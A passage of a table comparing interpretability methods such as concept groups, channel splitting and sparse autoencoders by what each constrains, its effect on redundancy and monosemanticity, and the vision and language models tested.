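| Compositional networks | Correlation within and between groups | Raised within groups by design | More consistent, on a measure that favours groups | VGG, ResNet and DenseNet |
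| Concept groups | Where the channels in a group are active | Raised within groups by design | More unique detectors in most cases | Convolutional networks, including a small one on artificial images |
| Selectivity penalty | Preference for one class | Not measured | Not measured; more selectivity lowered accuracy | ResNet-18, ResNet-20, VGG-16 |
| Channel splitting | Incoming connections of one channel | Not measured; could rise | Two concepts largely separated | ResNet-50 |
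| Sparse autoencoders | Number of features active at once | Near-duplicates among dictionary features in language models | More monosemantic than neurons in vision-language models | ResNet-18, CLIP, language models |
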